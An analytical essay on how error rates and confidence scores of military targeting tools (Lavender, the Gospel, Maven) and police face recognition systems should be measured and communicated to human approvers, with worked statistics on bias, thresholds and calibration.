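### An error rate as a licence to stop checking

By the officers' account, they became less careful once they knew that about one name in ten was wrong. The army responded to that finding by letting them stop looking for the wrong names. One officer explained that even if you were not sure about a particular case, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it."

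B., one of the officers who defended this, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in wartime it made sense to spend an intelligence officer's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that the army had to accept the resulting mistakes. Human review takes time, and an exhausted or vengeful reviewer might be worse than none.

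One reply is that a known average can justify a policy but never a single strike. This is partly right. The 90% figure is the same whether the man on the screen commands a company or drives an ambulance, but checking who now carries his phone or where he works could show which he is. An officer who relies on the average when he could easily learn more is ignoring evidence that might save the man's life.

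But the reply is too simple. The man is on the list because of his own contacts and movements, so the alert is some evidence about him in particular. Commanders also act on tips from informants who are sometimes wrong, and no amount of checking would make the commanders certain. It is hard to see how a policy could be justified if none of the strikes under it were justified.

A better objection is that the 90% figure did not justify the policy either. It was a good reason to use the list when deciding whom to investigate. To justify dropping the investigation, the army would have had to compare the list alone with the list plus a proper check, and the officers mention no such comparison. B.'s remark about the grieving soldier supports choosing reviewers carefully, but it doesn't show that the software alone did better than the software followed by a calm reviewer.

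Suppose that an hour's work on each name would clear half of the people wrongly marked and no real militants. Checking 100 names would take 100 hours and spare five of the ten men wrongly marked, along with anyone who would have died beside them. One hundred analysts working ten hours a day could check all 37,000 names in 37 days and spare about 1,850 men. An army that could not wait that long could check each name shortly before the strike and carry out fewer strikes. Two of the officers said that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. With a limit like that, one wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole family for no military gain, so catching five wrong names would be well worth 100 hours of work. Whether the law requires the check depends on the duty to take precautions in attack.

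Dropping the checks also removed the means of knowing the error rate. The 90% accuracy figure came from a list made before officers lowered the threshold, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone drew a new sample afterward.

If the IDF's version is correct, the same 10% is much less alarming, because analysts examine every name independently and the list's error rate is mostly the share of names they should expect to reject. The analysts' records could help test the two accounts. If 10% of the names were wrong and analysts caught most of the mistakes, they should have refused nearly one name in ten. A refusal rate close to zero would support the officers who described themselves as a rubber stamp. The IDF's statement gives no refusal rate.

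### The Gospel and doubts about what counts as correct

Some of the Israeli officers doubted that anyone could say exactly when Lavender was right. One asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the group in various ways but draws no salary from it, or if he used to belong and has since left. He called the boundary vague. Two careful analysts with the same facts could disagree about such a man, and a single accuracy figure would not show their disagreement.

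The problem may be worse for the Gospel, which suggests buildings as targets. A militant may rent one flat in a block of forty, or may have moved out last year. If checkers counted any building with some link to a militant as correct, the Gospel could score very highly, but an approver would still not know whether the building was currently in military use or who else was inside.

The officers who gave a figure for Lavender gave no comparable figure for the Gospel, and other reports about the Gospel concern its speed. The Conversation, citing an earlier +972 investigation, reports that it generates targets "almost automatically" and that a former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory". The RUSI commentary also says the military's use of AI in Gaza has been more about speed than accuracy. Its author had previously argued that the Gospel had a more limited role in targeting,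 but acknowledges that later reports about Lavender challenged many assumptions.

Human Rights Watch finds that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a reason to distrust the tools' results, but an approver who knows it still can't tell whether one result in ten is wrong or one in two.

### Maven's 60%

The American figures concern a different kind of task. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, includes computer-vision models that recognise objects and the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by Palantir that displays the models' detections. People often call both Maven, but an accuracy figure for the models does not measure the platform's accuracy.

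In trials in the Middle East in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone about 60% of the time, according to Defense One (2017). Just over a week and several software updates later, it was right about 80% of the time, a figure that Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated. An approver who had heard only the first figure would have underestimated the software's accuracy by about 20 percentage points within two weeks.

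Press reports in 2024 said Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training images were mostly of deserts, and the software did worse in other terrain. The two tests may have used different objects, sensors and landscapes, so the drop from the earlier figure of 80% does not show that the software got worse.

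It is also unclear whether the 60% is a hit rate or a positive predictive value. An approver could learn little from a hit rate without the false-positive rate. Suppose the software finds 60 of the 100 tanks among 1,000 vehicles. If it also mislabels 1% of the other 900 vehicles as tanks, it produces nine false alarms, and about 87% of its alerts are correct. If it mislabels 10%, it produces 90 false alarms, and only 40% are correct.

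The software's lower score than human analysts is less serious than it looks, because analysts are supposed to review its labels, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. But the benefit depends on where they look. If the 60% is a hit rate and analysts examine only the objects the software has marked, they will miss the other 40% of tanks. If they also recognise only 84% of the tanks they are shown, they and the software together will find about half of all the tanks, fewer than the analysts would find alone. To do better than either alone, someone has to search some of the images the software left unmarked, which takes the time the software was supposed to save.

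Most public evidence of the system's value concerns the labor it saves. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents as a success for frontline users working with technology companies. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is an impressive gain in productivity, but it doesn't show what share of the targets were correct.

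No newer public figure seems to have replaced the 60% since the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before it. CSIS also claims that the system can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, and that by all accounts its performance has improved dramatically since the exercises. Both claims may be right, but CSIS doesn't support either with an error rate. It is also not publicly known whether the people who approved targets in Iran had such a figure.

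The 60% figure does not show that 400 of those 1,000 targets were wrong. The models have changed since 2024, humans were supposed to review the results, and many targets in a planned campaign come from existing intelligence files instead of new detections in video. The platform also now does more than recognise objects. A former chief technology officer for Maven, quoted by CSIS, said that large language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns in thousands of detections. Tests of object recognition do not measure how often the software misreads intentions.

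### The Minab school and stale records

Any such test became a much weaker guide to safety on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

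The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separating them went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. American records still classified the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one corrected the database. The imagery they used was reportedly seven years old.

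The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so these details come from officials who spoke to reporters. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, staff at US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System and apparently expected it to spot stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

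Even if Palantir is right about its software, the approver could have been badly misled. Engineers test an image classifier by comparing its labels for a set of pictures with the correct ones. A classifier that outlined the school and labelled it "building" would pass. The fatal mistake was in the record that connected the building to the Revolutionary Guards, and an ordinary classifier test does not check that record. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of objects, and the file on each object's use is right 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, only about 94% of the resulting targets are what the approver thinks they are. An approver who hears only the 99% figure would expect one mistake in 100 targets instead of about six.

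If engineers had tested accuracy using the target database as the ground truth, they would have missed the error and scored the school as a correctly identified military site. Reviewers who consult the same file one after another have a similar problem, because each approval looks like confirmation but adds no independent evidence. Checking a recent photograph might have been enough to prevent the strike, since the walls, separate entrances and playground were visible in satellite images taken years earlier.

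The weaknesses in the records were already known. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and in the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and the replacement system is years behind schedule. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone used it at Minab. No error rate for the database is public. Even without one, an approver could learn something from when the newest image was taken and when someone last confirmed what the building was for.

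Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares target files with recent imagery or public maps could well have caught the error at Minab, but approvers would need to know how often it misses such errors. If 200 of 10,000 files were out of date and the software caught 80% of them, it would miss 40, and approvers would see those 40 targets as already checked by the software.

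## Error rates by demographic group in police face recognition

Far more is public about the errors of police face recognition than about those of military targeting systems, and some published results give error rates by ethnicity, sex and age. Approvers need these separate rates because an overall rate can hide large differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the test database returned somebody anyway. The rate was 0.04% for white people and 9.9% for Black women. An officer who knew only the overall rate would overestimate the risk of a false match for a white person and underestimate it for a Black woman.

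### How a search produces a false match

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train the software on many photographs to give two pictures of the same person a high similarity score and pictures of two different people a low one. Police use the software in two ways. In live face recognition, cameras film people in the street, and the software compares each face with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police use a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture and gets a list of candidates from a database of known faces. A false match in live recognition affects a passer-by, while one in a retrospective search affects someone in the database,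 who may never have been near the crime.

Each face added to the watchlist or database increases the chance that the software will match a stranger. If it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of ten million faces for someone who is not there will return about ten false matches. With *N* faces and a false-match rate of *q* per comparison, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *q*. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. The table uses a *q* of one in a million.

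| Faces in the watchlist or database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 17,000 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

National Physical Laboratory (2026) measured how watchlist size affects false matches in Corsight's live face recognition software. The software wrongly flagged about one person in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 with 1,800 images, as reported in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

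Police can offset the extra false matches from a larger database by setting a stricter threshold. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best software searched 1.6 million mugshots and returned a false match in about one search in 300, while missing about one correct match in 2,000. But those tests used good photographs for both the search and the database. With poorer pictures, a threshold strict enough to exclude false matches also excludes many correct ones.

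In the 2025 British test, comparing even good photographs of two identical twins gave similarity scores in the range typical of two photographs of the same person.

### What NIST found in 2019 and since

NIST uses non-public photographs to test software that companies choose to submit. In 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms, and the false-positive rates of many of them differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, according to the local news site South West Londoner.

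The software has improved greatly since then, but large differences remain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that for the ten best algorithms in more recent NIST results, the average false-positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, about 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and about 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. For the top algorithm of March 2025, the rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences persisted in results from September 2026.

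NIST calculates these rates from over a billion pairs of good photographs of different people, using country of origin in place of race. The test is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the broad pattern, but photographs from different countries also differ in camera and lighting. Some countries may also put the wrong name on visa photographs more often, in which case the test would count two pictures of the same person as a false match. The ratio for a narrow group, such as West African women over 65, is less certain because it rests on less data. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that error rates in practice differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. He may be right about his own customers, but the Federation cites only a personal communication from him, not a published test.

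An officer could not apply either factor directly to an alert. NIST's demographic tests compare one pair of faces at a time, under conditions like those at a passport desk, whereas a police search compares one picture, often a bad one, with thousands or millions of others. The results give good reason to expect more false matches for some groups, but police need a test of their own system to know how many.

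### Live systems and the choice of threshold

The Met won Home Office funding for such a test in August 2021. National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use. The test covered live searches, retrospective searches, and searches that an officer starts by photographing someone with a phone. The 401 volunteers came from the police cadets and from agencies that supply actors and extras.

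Differences in error rates between groups depended on the threshold. Brian Sims, writing in a security trade magazine, reports that the differences were not statistically significant at some settings. According to *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025), the Met uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64, at which it regards the system as balanced by ethnicity and gender.

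Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that others dispute that the test showed an absence of bias. A strict threshold leaves few false matches in any test, so even a large difference between groups could be due to chance. In the laboratory's 2025 test of the custody-photograph software, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, and the laboratory judged the variation at that setting too small to assess as statistically significant. This does not show that the two rates were equal. However, a strict threshold does reduce the number of people wrongly flagged in every group, which is a good reason to use one whether or not the remaining errors are evenly spread.

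A threshold that works for one product may be useless for another, because similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable. Essex Police planned to run its live system at 0.6 or above to achieve similar false-positive rates across groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the test of NEC's software, while Essex used Corsight's. The force therefore had no evidence that 0.6 would have the same effect on its own system. It later paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

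The 2026 laboratory test of Corsight's software found a hit rate of 89% and no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity. But when researchers from the University of Cambridge tested the system in operation with paid actors, it identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, although false matches were extremely rare. A commander who relied on the laboratory hit rate would have put far too much trust in the absence of an alert as a sign that no wanted person had passed.

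### The Police National Database

The software that searches the Police National Database is older and performed worse. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's photograph was in the database and 3,914 in which it was not. The database held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them custody photographs, split roughly equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. In the table, a false match means the software returned at least one candidate for a person who was not in the database.

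| Threshold | Correct person returned | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

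At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white people, 0.04%, has a standard error just as large and probably reflects a single false match. The difference between the groups is still very unlikely to be due to chance. As the threshold falls, the ratio shrinks to about four, while the gap grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. The gap matters more to an approver than the ratio because it shows how many more searches return an innocent person.

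Even a separate figure for Black people can be misleading, because the 5.5% rate combines 9.9% for Black women with 0.4% for Black men. At the same threshold, the rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

For a candidate list, the base rate is the share of searches in which the person in the photograph is in the database. Suppose this is one in five, the threshold is 0.75, and the test rates hold. About 66% of the searches that return anyone will then include the right person, but the share is 91% for white people and 39% for Black women. An officer told only the overall figure would greatly underestimate the lists' reliability for white people and overestimate it for Black women.

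Error rates in police work could be quite different from those in the test. The police database has about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test, and police often search it with poor CCTV stills. The database also presumably has a much larger share of white men, which would give a white suspect more chances of a false match and could narrow the gap.

A false match harms the person the software returns rather than the person in the photograph, although the two usually belong to the same group. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly listed as the top candidate if police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests and used a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of those arrests but 29% of the false top candidates. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false top candidates, and Black women made up 1% and 9%. The test database held equal numbers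 of each group, so these shares would change with the real database.

A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches in the test, but the software then returned the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Police would fail to identify Black suspects more often than white or Asian suspects, including when the victim was Black.

### A higher threshold, adopted and reversed

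According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that the software was producing too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Inspectors later dated both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

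The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. NPCC documents describe this as a significant loss of operational effectiveness. The forces' concern was reasonable because a correct match from a blurred CCTV image may score too low to pass a strict threshold. In a rape or murder investigation, a long list of candidates can be worth checking even if only one of them is the right person.

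But the drop from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost. Suppose 10 of the 42 lost results in every 100 searches contained the right person. The lower threshold would then give police ten more chances to solve a crime and 32 more lists on which everyone was innocent. If only two contained the right person, the trade-off would be much worse. To find out, the council could have taken a random sample of the lost results and checked what became of the candidates. It could also have allowed the lower threshold only for the most serious crimes, with a warning on the extra candidates.

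Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's face recognition, said the episode raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The government replies that people check every result. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator reviews the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and investigators must always look for other evidence. These checks are valuable, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that people may be unable to correct the software's mistakes, which tend to occur on difficult faces.

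The Home Office did not publish the test until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had first heard of the bias the week before, about 14 months after the police chiefs had, and that it found this disappointing. Police and crime commissioners speaking for their national association, the APCC, said it seemed clear that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

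The Home Office summary describes the bias only in words, stating that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly in its results. An officer reading that could not tell whether the rate of such errors for Black women was 1% or 70%. The Home Office and the NPCC also refused to disclose the current threshold, but the summary gives a hit rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, a threshold of 0.85 is too strict to reach that hit rate, which suggests that the current threshold is about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

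Police say they reissued training and guidance to remind users of the manual checks. A government survey of 779 database users, covered in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, casts doubt on how much of it reached them. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. About a third did not know that a match fails to meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so they may not be representative.

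In late 2026, the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to, according to its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. The inspectors also found custody images that police should have deleted but could still search, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Each of these images adds to the chance of a false match and puts at risk someone who should no longer be in the database.

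As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches to the NPCC, but the inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any. Big Brother Watch says police wrongfully arrested a man after a face search and held him for nine hours. It also says police still use the old software at biased settings. The Home Office says the replacement, from Idemia, can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. Police had expected it to be operational in 2026, but the government now plans to make it available in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

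### False alerts in London, per face and per alert

The Metropolitan Police's live face recognition system produced many false alerts in its early years. In 2019, researchers at the University of Essex could verify only 8 of 42 matches (19%) from the Met's trials as correct, though the unverified matches were not necessarily wrong. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false, according to Big Brother Watch. The Met could describe this as an error rate of 0.081% because it divided false alerts by faces scanned, but an officer acting on one of those alerts had a seven in eight chance of stopping the wrong person.

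The Met's figures for September 2024 to September 2025 are much better. Its officers deployed the cameras 203 times, scanned more than three million faces and received 2,077 alerts, of which they found ten to be false.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
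| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3,000,000 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives the 0.0003% figure and calls it exceptionally low. That figure is useful to a Londoner who wants to know how likely the cameras are to misidentify her. An officer responding to an alert needs the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 0.5%. That is still a very good result, with about 199 alerts in 200 identifying the right person. The true share of errors could be higher if the Met counted unresolved alerts as correct.

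Two more recent trials show why an officer can learn little from the rate of false alerts per face scanned. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, and police made 173 arrests. In a trial on London's railways, police scanned more than 500,000 faces and also had one false match, but the cameras did not lead directly to any arrests, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The false alert rates per face are almost the same, but the rates per alert could be very different, since a false match may be one alert among hundreds or the only one.

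An alert can also be correct without giving grounds for an arrest. The Met made 962 arrests from its 2,077 alerts, or about 46%. Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Their share is not an error rate, because the watchlist includes people whose compliance with court conditions officers want to check, such as registered sex offenders. But an officer who treated every correct match as a wanted suspect would still be wrong more than half the time.

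### Who the false alerts fell on

Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. South West Londoner reports that the Met also attributed the imbalance partly to where it had deployed the cameras.

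Even a sample of ten false alerts can be informative. If the software were equally likely to flag any innocent passer-by, the chance of at least eight of them involving Black people would depend on Black people's share of the faces scanned.

| Share of scanned faces belonging to Black people | Chance of eight or more in ten false alerts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

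By the usual 5% standard, the imbalance would be statistically insignificant only if Black people made up about half of those who passed the cameras. That is possible in some places, but it seems unlikely across 203 deployments in all 32 boroughs. Hyphen (2024) reported that the campaign group StopWatch had criticised the lack of information on the ethnicity of people scanned. Without that information, nobody outside the force can check the claim.

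A significant result would not prove that the algorithm was at fault. If the watchlist contained a large share of Black people, each Black passer-by would be compared with more people who look somewhat like him, and even software with the same error rate for every pair of faces would wrongly flag him more often. The Met could separate these explanations by publishing the make-up of the watchlist and of the crowds, which it could estimate from a sample instead of recording everyone's ethnicity. Whether the cause was the algorithm, the watchlist or the location makes little difference to the person stopped.

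For an officer, the relevant error rate is the share of each group's alerts that are false. If half of the 2,077 alerts concerned Black people, about 0.8% of those alerts would be false, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. If only a fifth concerned Black people, the rates would be about 1.9% and 0.1%. In both cases an alert about a Black person is more likely to be wrong, but it is still about 98% or 99% likely to be right. The imbalance is a serious matter for public policy because the mistakes fall so heavily on one group, but it is not a good reason for an officer to dismiss an alert.

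### What an officer needs to know at the moment of an alert

In February 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, after a false alert. They held him for 30 minutes, although he showed several identity documents. Hyphen cites a BBC figure that about one alert in 40 was false in the first part of that year, so before speaking to him, an officer would have been right to think the match was probably correct.

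The documents should have changed that. If one alert in 40 is false, the odds that a match is correct are 39 to 1. Suppose that nearly every innocent person could produce such documents, but only one wanted person in 1,000 could produce equally convincing ones in a false name. The documents would then lower the odds to about 1 to 26, so the alert would very likely be wrong. Even at the present rate of about one false alert in 200, the chance that the officer had the right man would be only about 17%. A low error rate can therefore justify approaching someone and asking a few questions, but it doesn't justify refusing to believe the answers.

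An officer on the street should know how many recent alerts were false at the current threshold and watchlist size. She should also see the number of false alerts for each demographic group, so that she can tell when a group's error rate is based on only two or three people. She needs to know why the person is on the watchlist, since checking court conditions calls for a different conversation from making an arrest on a warrant. The similarity score adds little unless the force has tested how often alerts with that score are correct.

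Some officers may misuse the error rates by checking less carefully when the person is white. Forces can reduce that risk by requiring the same minimum checks for everyone and adding checks for groups with higher error rates. The Met currently does not officially record who has completed its live face recognition training and does not refresh that training, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. It would therefore struggle to show that its officers had received any of these figures.

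An investigator with a candidate list needs to know more than an officer in the street, because the right person may not be in the database. She should know how often searches at the current threshold return only innocent people, for photographs of this quality and for people in the same demographic group as the person pictured. The average error rate for good photographs would have helped little in the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in an American jail after a search based on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The investigator also needs to recheck the original evidence. Police in the United States detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

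## Testing whether a confidence score means what it says

An officer who sees a score of 90 beside a face or a vehicle will naturally read it as a 90% chance that the system is right. To check this, her organisation has to compare the scores of past alerts with whether those alerts turned out to be correct. It can use the same random, blind audit that measures the share of correct alerts, as long as the auditors also record each alert's score.

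### Comparing scores with results

Auditors sort the checked alerts into bands by score. In each band, they compare the average score with the share of alerts that were correct. In this invented example, they have checked 1,000 alerts.

| Score band | Alerts | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 100 | 10% | 8 | 8% | 2 points |
| 20–40 | 150 | 30% | 36 | 24% | 6 points |
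| 40–60 | 200 | 50% | 80 | 40% | 10 points |
| 60–80 | 250 | 70% | 140 | 56% | 14 points |
| 80–100 | 300 | 90% | 216 | 72% | 18 points |

The scores are too high in every band, which engineers call overconfidence. An approver who sees a 90 expects 10 alerts in 100 to be wrong, but 28 are. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, but this system's points fall further below it as the score rises.

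The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of alerts in each band:

**ECE = sum over bands of (alerts in band / all alerts) × |share correct − average score|**

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

Even a perfectly calibrated system will show some error, because the share correct in each band varies by chance. With 100 alerts divided equally among the five bands, its ECE would average about 0.07. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that make quick decisions, therefore compares each ECE with the value that a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would get by chance. For the 1,000 alerts in the table, that value is about 0.02, so chance cannot explain an ECE of 0.12.

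A low ECE does not make a score useful. Of the 1,000 alerts, 480 were correct, so a system that gave every alert a score of 48% would have an ECE of zero, yet its scores would not help approvers tell correct alerts from wrong ones. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) cites a finding that a trivial model of this kind can beat real repairs on standard calibration measures.

The Brier score detects such a system. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the score as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a correct alert and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If every alert has its band's average score, the overconfident system in the table gets 0.222, while the one that always gives 48% gets 0.250. The overconfident system does better because its higher-scored alerts are still more often correct. Replacing each of its scores with the share correct in that band would lower its Brier score to 0.205.

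The auditors also have to choose which cases to include. A system that examines a whole population gives nearly everyone a very low score, and those easy cases can dominate the ECE. *Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry* (2026), a mining study, reports an ECE of 0.020 for a model that gave about 90% of its cases a probability below 10%. When every score band counted equally, the error was 0.107. An approver sees only alerts, so she needs the ECE for alerts.

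A good test result doesn't guarantee that any single alert is right. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) audited two AI models, Laya and Jev, that choose between written options, for example to identify what a person is asking a voice assistant to do. Jev gave 728 of its answers in Portuguese a probability of 1.00, and four of them were wrong.

### When targets become rarer

Developers often test on data in which targets are much more common than they will be in use, because a test with few targets gives a poor estimate of the hit rate. A score calibrated on such data will be far too high where targets are rare.

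The correction uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. Let *s* be the score, *b* the base rate in the test and *b′* the base rate in use. Dividing the odds implied by the score by the odds of a target in the test gives the strength of the evidence about this case alone:

**Strength of evidence = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]**

Multiplying that by the odds of a target in use gives the corrected odds:

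**Corrected odds = strength of evidence × [*b′* / (1 − *b′*)]**

In a test where half the cases are targets, a calibrated score of 90% raises the odds of a target ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. Where 1% of cases are targets, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or 1:11. The corrected probability is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

| Score calibrated where 50% are targets | Meaning where 10% are targets | Meaning where 1% are targets |
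|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

In the last column, an approver would need a score of about 99.9% to have a 90% chance of being right. A screen that rounds to whole numbers would show both this score and a score of 99.6% as 100, though the lower score would give only about a 72% chance of being right.

If the organisation is unsure of the new base rate and calculates an 8% chance that the recommendation is correct at one plausible value and a 50% chance at another, the approver at least learns that a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance.

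### When the cases themselves change

The correction assumes that only the mix of cases has changed. Targets and non-targets must each still get high and low scores in the same proportions as in the test. A camera that moves from a district with many tanks to a similar one with few might meet this condition. If it moves from desert to forest, branches will hide parts of the tanks, farm machinery may look more like tanks, and a given score will no longer be equally strong evidence that an object is a tank.

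People's behaviour can change too. Yossi Sariel's book gives repeatedly changing phones as one example of what could raise a person's score. In a war, civilians who flee their homes may also lose, share and replace their phones, and so begin to resemble the suspects. Suppose this cuts the strength of evidence behind a score of 90% from 9 to 3. At a base rate of 1%, the probability is then about 3%, not the 8% that the correction gives. No calculation from the old test would reveal this, so the organisation would have to check new alerts.

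Brom found that a small drop in accuracy can make a confidence threshold unreliable. He set a threshold on clean text so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be right, then added typing errors and removed accents and punctuation. The accuracy of one version of Laya in Portuguese fell only from 97.3% to 93.9%, but in every trial fewer than 95% of the answers above the threshold were right. A threshold for Jev that worked in English met the 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language versions, although Jev's expected calibration error was at most 0.03 in all of them. The threshold accepted nearly all of Jev's answers, so a drop of a few points in overall accuracy was enough to miss the target.

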